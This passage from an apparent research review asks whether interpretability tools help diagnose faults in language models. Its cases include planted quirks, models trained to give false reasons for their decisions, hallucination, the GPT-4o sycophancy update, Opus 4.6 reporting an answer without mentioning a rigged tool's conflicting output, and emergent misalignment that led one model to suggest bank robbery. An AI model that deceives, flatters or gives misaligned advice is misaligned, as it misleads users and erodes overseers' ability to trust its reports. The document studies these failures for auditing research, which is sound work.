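The highest reading is about 20 times the lowest, even though the model with the lowest reading shows the quirk slightly more often. A researcher who tested only the model in the last row would have thought the logit lens was an excellent tool for this task.

This ranking did not hold for other quirks. For Italian food, training on conversations gave some of the weakest readings, about 0.001, while DPO with unrelated data reached 0.019. Changing the base model also altered the ranking in some cases, especially for the cake quirk. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so these effects are probably not due to chance, but the researchers checked this only on cake models, on which the tools generally do poorly.

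The most consistent result was that integrated DPO made quirks hard to read. For activation oracles and steering, it gave the lowest or second-lowest score, or close to it, for every quirk and both base models. The logit lens was an exception on Italian food. This result counts against the tools because integrated DPO is also the most realistic of the seven methods.

Quirks were harder still to diagnose in distilled copies of trained models, where activation oracles led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models. The rate was 28.9% for copies of models trained on conversations and 5.6% for copies of models trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data ordinarily used to plant quirks has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the activations. A distilled copy learns from another model's normal replies, so it may acquire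 the quirk without that trace.

They recommend distilled copies as hard test cases that take little computing power to make. These cases may not be realistic, though, since few real faults arise from training one model on the replies of a differently built one. Copying also did not always hide a quirk. When the original model had the quirk only because of an instruction in its prompt, oracles often diagnosed the quirk well in the copies, though it also showed up in some of these copies' ordinary text.

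Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that even a little mixing reliably weakens the traces. The conflict may be partly because these comparisons matched models by behaviour rate, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant documents fixed. One mixed cake model needed about 2.5 times as many cake examples as its unmixed counterpart to reach the same rate, so Minder and colleagues' mixed models may have been harder to read partly because they had learned the facts less well.

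SAEs did so badly that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. They applied the test for one quirk to models with a different quirk to estimate how high a score could get by chance. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 models exceeded this level, with 6.2% relevant features against a threshold of 5.7%. However, they tried only one published SAE, at a single layer of Gemma.

All these models have about a billion parameters, and a planted preference for Italian food is much less serious than deception. Larger models with more serious flaws might be easier or harder to interpret. The study still shows that a tool's score on one model organism, or on several made the same way, may not apply to others.

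### Damage from planting

Planting a behaviour can also make a model worse at other tasks. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. The rank correlation between the logit lens's performance and the models' scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, was 0.76. A tool that fails on a model that has lost general knowledge might therefore do better on one that has kept it.

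This does not give a simple way to correct the scores. Among models with a planted racial bias in medical decisions, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those with better medical knowledge. Among models with a planted gender bias, it revealed less about the bias in those that were better at conversation. All these results are correlations, so the damage may not have caused the differences.

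The study also advises against routinely mixing in chat data, because the models pick up its style. After training with one such dataset, 11.1% of a model's written reasoning came as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The recommended alternative is to train with DPO and then average the new weights with the original ones:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *qW*<sub>trained</sub>.

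One model's age bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, and the model recovered some of its lost medical knowledge as *q* fell.

### Ten decisions and a hidden rule

Even when a flaw is planted properly, a white-box tool may get credit for something the investigator could have learned by asking the model. *Pando* was designed to prevent this. It consists of 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car based on a description with ten fields, such as its year, colour and price. The rule uses one to four of these fields. For example, it might be to buy any car from 2010 or earlier.

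A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a false reason that names fields its decision rule ignores. Every investigator sees the same ten randomly chosen inputs and the tested model's decisions on them. Some also receive one tool's output for those inputs, or the reason the model gives when prompted. A language model uses this evidence to write a rule for when the tested model answers yes, and a second language model applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the tested model's decisions on those inputs that are predicted correctly.

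The researchers also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's stated reason, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. For an investigator who makes the best possible use of the evidence, the gain in accuracy from *W* is at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* measures how much information *W* gives about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already provide. If that is zero, the tool cannot help such an investigator. Real investigators do not use their evidence perfectly, though, so a tool might still help them by pointing out something they had missed.

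| Evidence besides the ten decisions | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When models gave true reasons, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, the two gradient-based methods did best. RelP is a refinement of plain gradients that passes relevance scores back through the network. No other white-box tool in the table improved on the ten decisions alone by more than half a point. (Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another on the way to an answer.)

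The gains in accuracy are modest, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points. The improvement is clearer in how well investigators named the right fields, where RelP raised the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4% on models that gave no reasons. Investigators often found the right fields but not the exact thresholds, which limited their accuracy on new inputs.

The gain also may not all have come from information inside the model. *Pando* includes a simple program that considers many decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. It uses nothing from the model's internals, yet it scored 77.1% on models without reasons and 78.5% on those with false reasons, almost equal to RelP in the second case. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, but its scores still suggest that the language model without a tool could have learned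 more from the ten decisions.

### Reading the input or the decision

To find out why most of the tools failed, the researchers examined the importance scores that each tool gave to individual fields in 80 of the car-buying models. For plain gradients, let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The importance of a field is then

Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖∂Δ/∂*e*<sub>t</sub>‖,

summed over the tokens *t* that describe the field, where *e*<sub>t</sub> is the vector for token *t* at the model's input. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on whether the field was part of the hidden rule.

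The answer was about 56% for RelP, 19% for plain gradients and less than 2.5% for the methods not based on gradients. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended only on which field it was, so the score for colour, say, would be much the same whether or not the model used colour to decide. Some saliency maps failed in a similar way in 2018, hardly changing when researchers randomised the network. The logit lens mostly measured the model's representation of the car, which had little to do with the decision.

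An AI agent then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to improve on these methods. Its best version was only one or two points more accurate than RelP, and the agent found no new source of information.

*Pando* favours gradient methods in one respect, because every possible cause is a labelled field in the text. A sycophantic chatbot has no field marked "flattery" whose gradient an investigator could add up. The rules are also artificial. With four fields, even RelP scored only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% without a tool.

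Results for individual models are unreliable too. When *How to train your model organism* repeated the RelP investigation five times on one model with a three-field rule, accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and no run recovered the whole rule. The same study retrained 80 of the models with DPO, which restored some of the conversational ability they had lost. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability, so its poor result may partly reflect how *Pando*'s models were trained.

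### Equal inputs or separate budgets

In *AuditBench*, the best black-box tools could try new inputs but the SAE tool could not, so the extra inputs may explain part of their lead. *Pando* gives every tool the same ten inputs, so it better tests whether a tool extracts anything useful from the model's internals.

But equal inputs also mean that a black-box investigator can't choose the next question. The obvious way to test whether price matters is to change only the price, and no investigator in *Pando* can do that. RelP's advantage was about ten points when investigators saw only three inputs, and it shrank as the number rose towards 50. A developer who can easily query a model thousands of times might therefore gain much less from RelP than the investigators in the table did.

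For that developer, it makes more sense to let each method work in the way that suits it, as long as the comparison counts everything each method uses. Counting questions alone would miss some of this. Minder and colleagues gave their black-box agent ten times as many questions as the agent with the tool, but the tool had already run 10,000 passages through both versions of the model, and it needed a copy of the model from before the flaw was planted.

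## Hallucination and sycophancy in models where nobody planted them

When a model invents a citation in ordinary use, nobody has a record of the cause, so testers can't mark an explanation right or wrong as they can in an auditing game. Instead, they have to test the explanation's predictions and compare it with what people have learned without the tool, either by varying the questions or by looking at how developers trained the model.

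### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Chatbots decline some questions because developers train them to, which we know without looking inside the models. Google, for example, trained Gemma 2 partly on examples that encourage refusals, because these made it more factual. We still need to explain why a model that can decline sometimes invents an answer.

Anthropic's researchers, whose diagnosis of the false Karpathy citation appeared earlier, began with a simpler case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it does not recognise, and compared this with the same question about Michael Jordan. Before tracing the features, their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. Their account has four steps:

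1. Features that respond to the format of a chat between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model is inclined to decline by default.
2. Any name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen this inclination.
3. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.
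4. Once the refusal is out of the way, features related to sport and to Jordan produce "basketball".

For Batkin, nothing suppresses the refusal. Features related to sport still push the model to name a sport, but the refusal is stronger, so the model apologises.

The researchers tested the account by turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". Karpathy's name activated some of the same recognition features, more weakly than Jordan's did but apparently strongly enough to suppress the refusal.

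In one experiment, turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question unexpectedly did not make the model decline, so these features seem to matter less than the account suggests.

The account identifies some of the features involved and partly explains the failure. Turning down the recognition features also made the model decline the Karpathy question, which fixes the failure for a single prompt. But a developer would need to know whether the same change reduces false citations in general without making the model refuse questions it can answer, and experiments on a few prompts cannot establish that. They also do not show what share of invented citations arises this way. The researchers acknowledge that they chose cases where their method gave some insight, and that in many others it did not.

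Someone without the tool could have discovered part of this by asking the model for papers by twenty researchers, some famous and some obscure. If it invented papers mainly for the famous ones, familiarity would be an obvious possible cause. The tool contributed the idea that refusal is the default and that recognition switches it off, which is harder to guess from the answers.

### Features for known and unknown names

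Ferrando and colleagues tested a similar idea on many more names. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each SAE feature, they then calculated

*s* = *f*<sub>known</sub> − *f*<sub>unknown</sub>,

where *f* is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. To find a general feature, they looked at its lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature for which this was highest. They found a feature for unknown names by reversing the subtraction.

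The feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", but not on the correct versions. The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were active on more of these songs, and the features for known names on fewer.

In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% on 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which suggests that refusal depends on this direction. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it made the model invent details about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

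These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the activation itself, so Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random features at the same strength for comparison.

When the model recalls a fact, certain attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between words) carry it from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The researchers also found that adding the "unknown" feature to a familiar name made these heads pay less attention to that name. This shows how the feature could stop the model from retrieving facts it has stored.

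On this task, the internal feature contained information that the model's own answer did not. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even when it had got every fact about that name wrong.

The study is less informative about mistakes like the Karpathy citation. A model has learned some facts about Karpathy and not others, so under Ferrando and colleagues' rules he would either count as known or be dropped from the data. They looked separately for a feature that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones when the model does not decline to answer. The best one in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and had an AUROC of 0.732. That score is modest, and the natural comparison is with the probabilities the model gives its own words, which can be obtained without an SAE.

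The familiar-name account also does not explain why models invent answers about unfamiliar names. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about made-up people and things, using 15 relations such as which instrument someone plays. Every name was unknown, yet some relations led to many more inventions than others. Their explanation is that some relations are nearly linear, meaning that one calculation,

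*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

turns the model's vector *s* for a subject into its vector *o* for the answer. The model can apply this calculation to a made-up subject as easily as to a real one, and so has an answer ready when it ought to decline. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. If we square these figures, linearity accounts for between about a third and 70% of the variation. So even for simple questions, whether a model recognises the name is only part of the story.

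### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A detector does not need an account of the cause. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on long answers full of names, dates and citations. A Claude model with web search labelled each one as supported or not, and the probe learned to calculate

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

for every token, where *h* is an activation from a late layer and σ converts the result to a probability. Each name receives the highest score of any of its tokens. In a second version, the researchers also trained small additions to the model's weights (LoRA).

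They compared the probes with three simpler measures of uncertainty. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the word it wrote. Entropy measures how widely it spread its probability over possible next words. For semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten continuations, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured the spread over the groups. The table gives AUROC scores for two Llama models:

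| Test | Best simple measure, 8B | Linear probe, 8B | Best simple measure, 70B | Linear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| Mathematics | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probes clearly outperformed the simple measures on long answers. On the smaller model, however, plain entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, and repeated sampling narrowly beat it on mathematics. The LoRA version of the probe scored higher than the simple measures throughout, but it changes the model slightly.

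Even with an AUROC of 0.867, most of a probe's warnings can be wrong. Suppose an answer contains 1,000 names and dates, of which 100 are invented, and a developer sets the alarm so that it wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. The linear probe on the larger model would then flag about 65 invented ones and 90 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline whenever the probe's score was high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

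Some of a probe's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels used to judge it. In a test with 904 errors that the researchers had inserted into accurate text, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The probes also mainly cover invented items, whereas many false statements wrongly connect real people and events.

When the researchers tested a probe on one model using text that a different model had written, its score usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The probe had no access to the second model's activations, so it could not have detected a failed recall or a suppressed refusal inside the model that made the error. It worked as a text classifier, presumably by drawing on what the first model knew about the subject. Larger models made better detectors, which fits this explanation. The probes are useful for finding doubtful names,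 but their success gives little support to any particular account of why the model invented them.

Internal signals do seem to help detect confabulations, which are errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares detection methods based on an answer's wording, its consistency across samples, or the model's internal state. Methods based on internal states were best at detecting confabulations, and methods based on wording were worst. In one setting, the uncertainty-based methods as a group still missed about half of the confabulations. The paper also warns that a detector can look good by flagging replies in which the model openly expresses uncertainty, which are not hallucinations.

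Better detectors continue to appear. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes beat linear ones. *HalluSAE* (2026) tries to explain errors as well as detect them. It picks four "high-purity" features from its 50 highest-ranked SAE features. The strongest examples for each of the four show the same kind of error, such as a changed number or a swapped name, and the paper treats this consistency as evidence that the features are meaningful. But researchers who select features for purity should expect consistent examples, and such examples do not show that the features caused the errors.

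### When the answer is already in the prompt

A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is in its prompt. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call this procedural hallucination. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds a long stretch of filler, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler, and asks for KEY1. The model should answer "apple" but may answer "banana". Accuracy falls as the filler grows, so distance is the cause visible without looking inside the model.

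The researchers first separated two kinds of error. In a gating error, the model produces something that is not a possible answer, such as a punctuation mark. In a binding error, it chooses the wrong word from about 50 candidates. In 800 trials with Qwen2.5-3B, each with 256 tokens of filler, the model was right only 20% of the time, and 64% of its errors were binding errors.

They then trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations in those binding errors. It recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model had the information and failed to use it, which they express as

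η = *I*(*V*; *Y*) / *I*(*V*; *H*).

Here *I*(*V*; *Y*) is how much the model's chosen word *Y* reveals about the correct word *V*, and *I*(*V*; *H*) is how much the activations *H* reveal. A low η means that information was available but unused. The 74% comes from the easiest condition. The probe recovered 39% with twice as much filler, and 12% in a harder task where the prompt gives the same key several values and asks for the first. In those conditions, much of the information may have been lost before the final layer, or it may have been present in a form that a linear probe couldn't recover.

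The researchers copied activations from successful runs into failed ones to locate the fault. Late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while late MLP layers tended to spoil it. The researchers then restated the correct value every 128 tokens to repair the fault. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

This repair is impressive, but it changes only the prompt, and anyone who suspected that distance was the problem could have tried it. It also does not test the claim about late layers, since a model with a different internal fault might also do better when the answer is nearby. Karim and colleagues designed control reminders, including some with the wrong value, but reported results only for the correct ones. Even correct reminders failed for Llama-3.2-3B on the harder task with 2,048 tokens of filler, because the model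 had mostly stopped producing possible answers.

The work covers little of ordinary hallucination because its prompts are artificial, most of its models have two or three billion parameters, and an invented citation usually doesn't come from a failure to read the prompt. Mistral-7B, a larger model, got 98.3% right with 1,024 tokens of filler when it had to write out its reasoning.

### Persona vectors

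The best-known cause of sycophancy is training. *PARROT* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark, summarises earlier experiments by Sharma and colleagues on preference models, a type of reward model. These models gave higher scores to answers that matched a user's beliefs, and training a chatbot to score well made it more sycophantic. A developer still has to find out whether a new model has become sycophantic and which data or rewards caused it.

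Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control traits such as sycophancy. Their automated system starts with a description of a trait, then collects and filters replies that do and don't show it. The vector *v* is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

A developer can monitor a model by calculating *h* · *v* during a conversation and looking for high values. The same calculation can screen training data by scoring each example reply before the model learns from it. In both cases, the obvious alternative is to have a language model read the reply and rate how sycophantic it is.

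A developer can steer with the vector by subtracting it while the model generates text, or by adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning should be less likely to build the trait into the weights.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy and hallucination in three open models. Subtracting the vector from the original models lowered both scores from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. The replies generally stayed coherent, but Llama's coherence fell to 40% under strong steering against hallucination.

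For preventative steering, they fine-tuned the models on data that showed the trait, which raised the scores to between 89% and 100% without steering. This part of the study therefore concerns traits that the researchers had trained in. They also measured how often the models obeyed harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test:

| Model | Vector | Trait score with strongest steering (%) | Harmful requests obeyed, no steering (%) | Harmful requests obeyed, strongest steering (%) |
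|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The hallucination vector changed the models' responses to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect happened to be welcome, but a developer who measured only hallucination, coherence and general knowledge would have missed it. If hallucinating is partly a failure to decline, as the familiar-name account suggests, the side effect may have occurred because a vector that separates invented answers from honest ones also separates answering from declining. Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering may mostly have counteracted damage from the fine-tuning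 data, which seemed to weaken refusals by itself.

The sycophancy vector had smaller side effects, and the safety tests gave different results. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Does a successful vector identify the cause?

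*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a sycophancy vector represents the cause of sycophancy just because subtracting it reduces sycophancy. The researchers compared a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The role vectors came from an existing library made without any data about sycophancy.

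Their test used 300 philosophical questions on which the user states an opinion. They measured

log *p*(answer that agrees with the user) − log *p*(the other answer),

and put each question in both possible orders, because one model chose option A 93% of the time. Three critical roles (sceptic, judge and devil's advocate) achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Yet the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one. Very different directions can therefore reduce the same behaviour, and success with one of them does not show that it caused the sycophancy in the first place.

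As a further check, random vectors were tested too. They had little effect in Gemma, but in Qwen they also reduced sycophancy on average. The critical roles in Qwen were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better than the random average, and the purpose-built vector had the same problem. So part of the improvement in Qwen may have come simply from disturbing the model.

Qwen still answered all 16 factual test questions correctly with the sceptic and judge vectors applied, so they did not make it contradict everything, though the test was small. The method also needs some sycophancy data, which the researchers used to tune the strength of each vector. The simplest alternative is to tell the model to be sceptical, and it is a strong one, since prompting beat every form of steering in *AxBench*.

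### Agreement and flattery

Using a single sycophancy vector also assumes that sycophancy is one thing. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separating three behaviours. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that would otherwise answer 6 but replies "5" shows sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a correct claim is genuine agreement. Adding "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whether or not the claim is correct.

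The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. This excludes cases where the model agrees out of ignorance, which is not sycophancy. They calculated a direction for each behaviour by difference in means.

In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both. The model seems to represent agreement first and distinguish genuine from sycophantic agreement later.

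Steering was used to test whether the directions affect behaviour separately. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the other two behaviours by at most 1.0. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering with the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

The first direction might simply represent falsehood, because sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in these data in whether the claim is true. But if it made the model say false things, it should also have made the model reject correct claims, and it mostly did not. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the direction relates to honesty. The praise direction is less surprising, because the researchers created the examples by adding compliments to the replies, and a model can easily represent whether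 a reply contains one.

They also tried less artificial questions. In one, a user asks what lies beneath Denver airport and suggests a secret military base. Before steering, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Steering affected sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours, so they were still separable, though less sharply. In longer conversations, steering towards sycophancy made the model give in only about a quarter of a turn earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5.

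These results are good evidence that agreement and flattery have partly separate internal causes, but not that internal tools detect either behaviour better than simpler tools do. The researchers identified sycophantic agreement by comparing the model's reply with its reply when the user expresses no opinion, and they measured praise with a text classifier.

The distinction does help explain why a general vector can work without being a precise diagnosis. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the sycophantic examples show agreement and the rest show praise. If *a* and *b* are the two separate directions, the general vector is roughly

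*v* ≈ *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Subtracting it reduces both behaviours, but a high reading on a monitor would not tell a developer which one had occurred.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch the problem before release.

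Before the release, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

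OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not mention probes, persona vectors or any other interpretability tool in its explanation.

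So the public found the failure by using the model, and fixing it did not require anyone to understand its cause. OpenAI did propose a cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The explanation fits what Sharma and colleagues found about preference models, but OpenAI presents it as an early assessment. OpenAI could have tested it by retraining the model without the new reward and checking whether the sycophancy disappeared, but it reports no such experiment.

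An interpretability tool might have given an earlier warning, but so might a simple behaviour test. OpenAI could have asked the same question several times, varying the user's stated opinion, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It has since begun adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Using a persona vector would also have required someone to decide in advance to monitor sycophancy, and a vector built from examples of agreement and praise might have missed replies that fuelled a user's anger.

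Interpretability tools could help more with finding which part of the training caused the failure. A developer could use a persona vector to score replies that users had rated up or down, and have a language model rate the same replies for sycophancy. If the vector flagged harmful training examples that the language model missed, and retraining without them made the model less sycophantic, the vector would have contributed to the diagnosis.

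## Explaining unexpected behaviour found in ordinary use

Developers know to test for hallucination and sycophancy, but models also do odd things that nobody has thought to test for. Such behaviour is harder to explain because the researcher starts without a list of likely causes. Much of the evidence that interpretability tools help here comes from case reports of successful investigations. A newer study tests whether the tools help people predict the results of experiments on such behaviour.

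### Four cases from the NLA paper

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) to investigate several puzzling behaviours, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The most useful result concerned early versions of the model, which sometimes answered an English message in another language. One message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions of the activations referred to Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the reply began and hardly ever referred to any other foreign language.

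The model seemed to have classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is good independent evidence for the diagnosis. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the problem goes away, but the researchers do not report one.

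In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had already worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

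They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original question and outweighed a feature for 92 on the tool's result. This supports the account, but it is a second reading of the model's internals, not an intervention. A simple experiment would be to set a problem too hard for the model to solve without the tool. If the account is right, the model should report the tool's answer. The prompt also stated that the user could not see the tool's output, which may be another reason the model did not mention it.

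The third case did include an intervention. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and used the difference between them to steer the model at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", although the method worked only about half the time. Some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers acknowledge that a vector made from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

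The researchers avoided this problem in a separate experiment. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not have promoted them directly. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice, but point out that it might represent the task's instructions rather than a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

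In the fourth case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its working kept arriving at 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training, and they used the NLA to investigate, so the tool did not supply this explanation, even if it was correct.

### A toxic persona

OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes starts behaving badly in general. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. This was not ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately trained the model on bad examples, but nobody had planted the wider behaviour and its cause was unknown.

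In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured the activity of 2.1 million SAE features on 44 test prompts, before and after the bad training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of the replies incoherent.

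The strongest feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's refusals by giving it a persona. Turning this "toxic persona" feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned such characters from its original training text. Because these characters typically give bad advice, training the model on bad advice makes it behave more like them in other ways too.

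The evidence for this explanation is much stronger than a display of coherent features would be. The toxic persona feature's activity distinguished every misaligned model in the study from the aligned ones. It also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the usual behaviour test showed no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time and brought the rate of such replies in misaligned models close to its original level.

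But neither result measures uplift. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they had no second team working without SAEs for comparison. When they used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad answers, some of the models' written reasoning also mentioned a "bad boy" persona, and someone reading it could have arrived at much the same hypothesis. Repairing the model did not require the SAE either, since fewer than 150 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code.

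Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the case was relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training.

### Questions without a known answer

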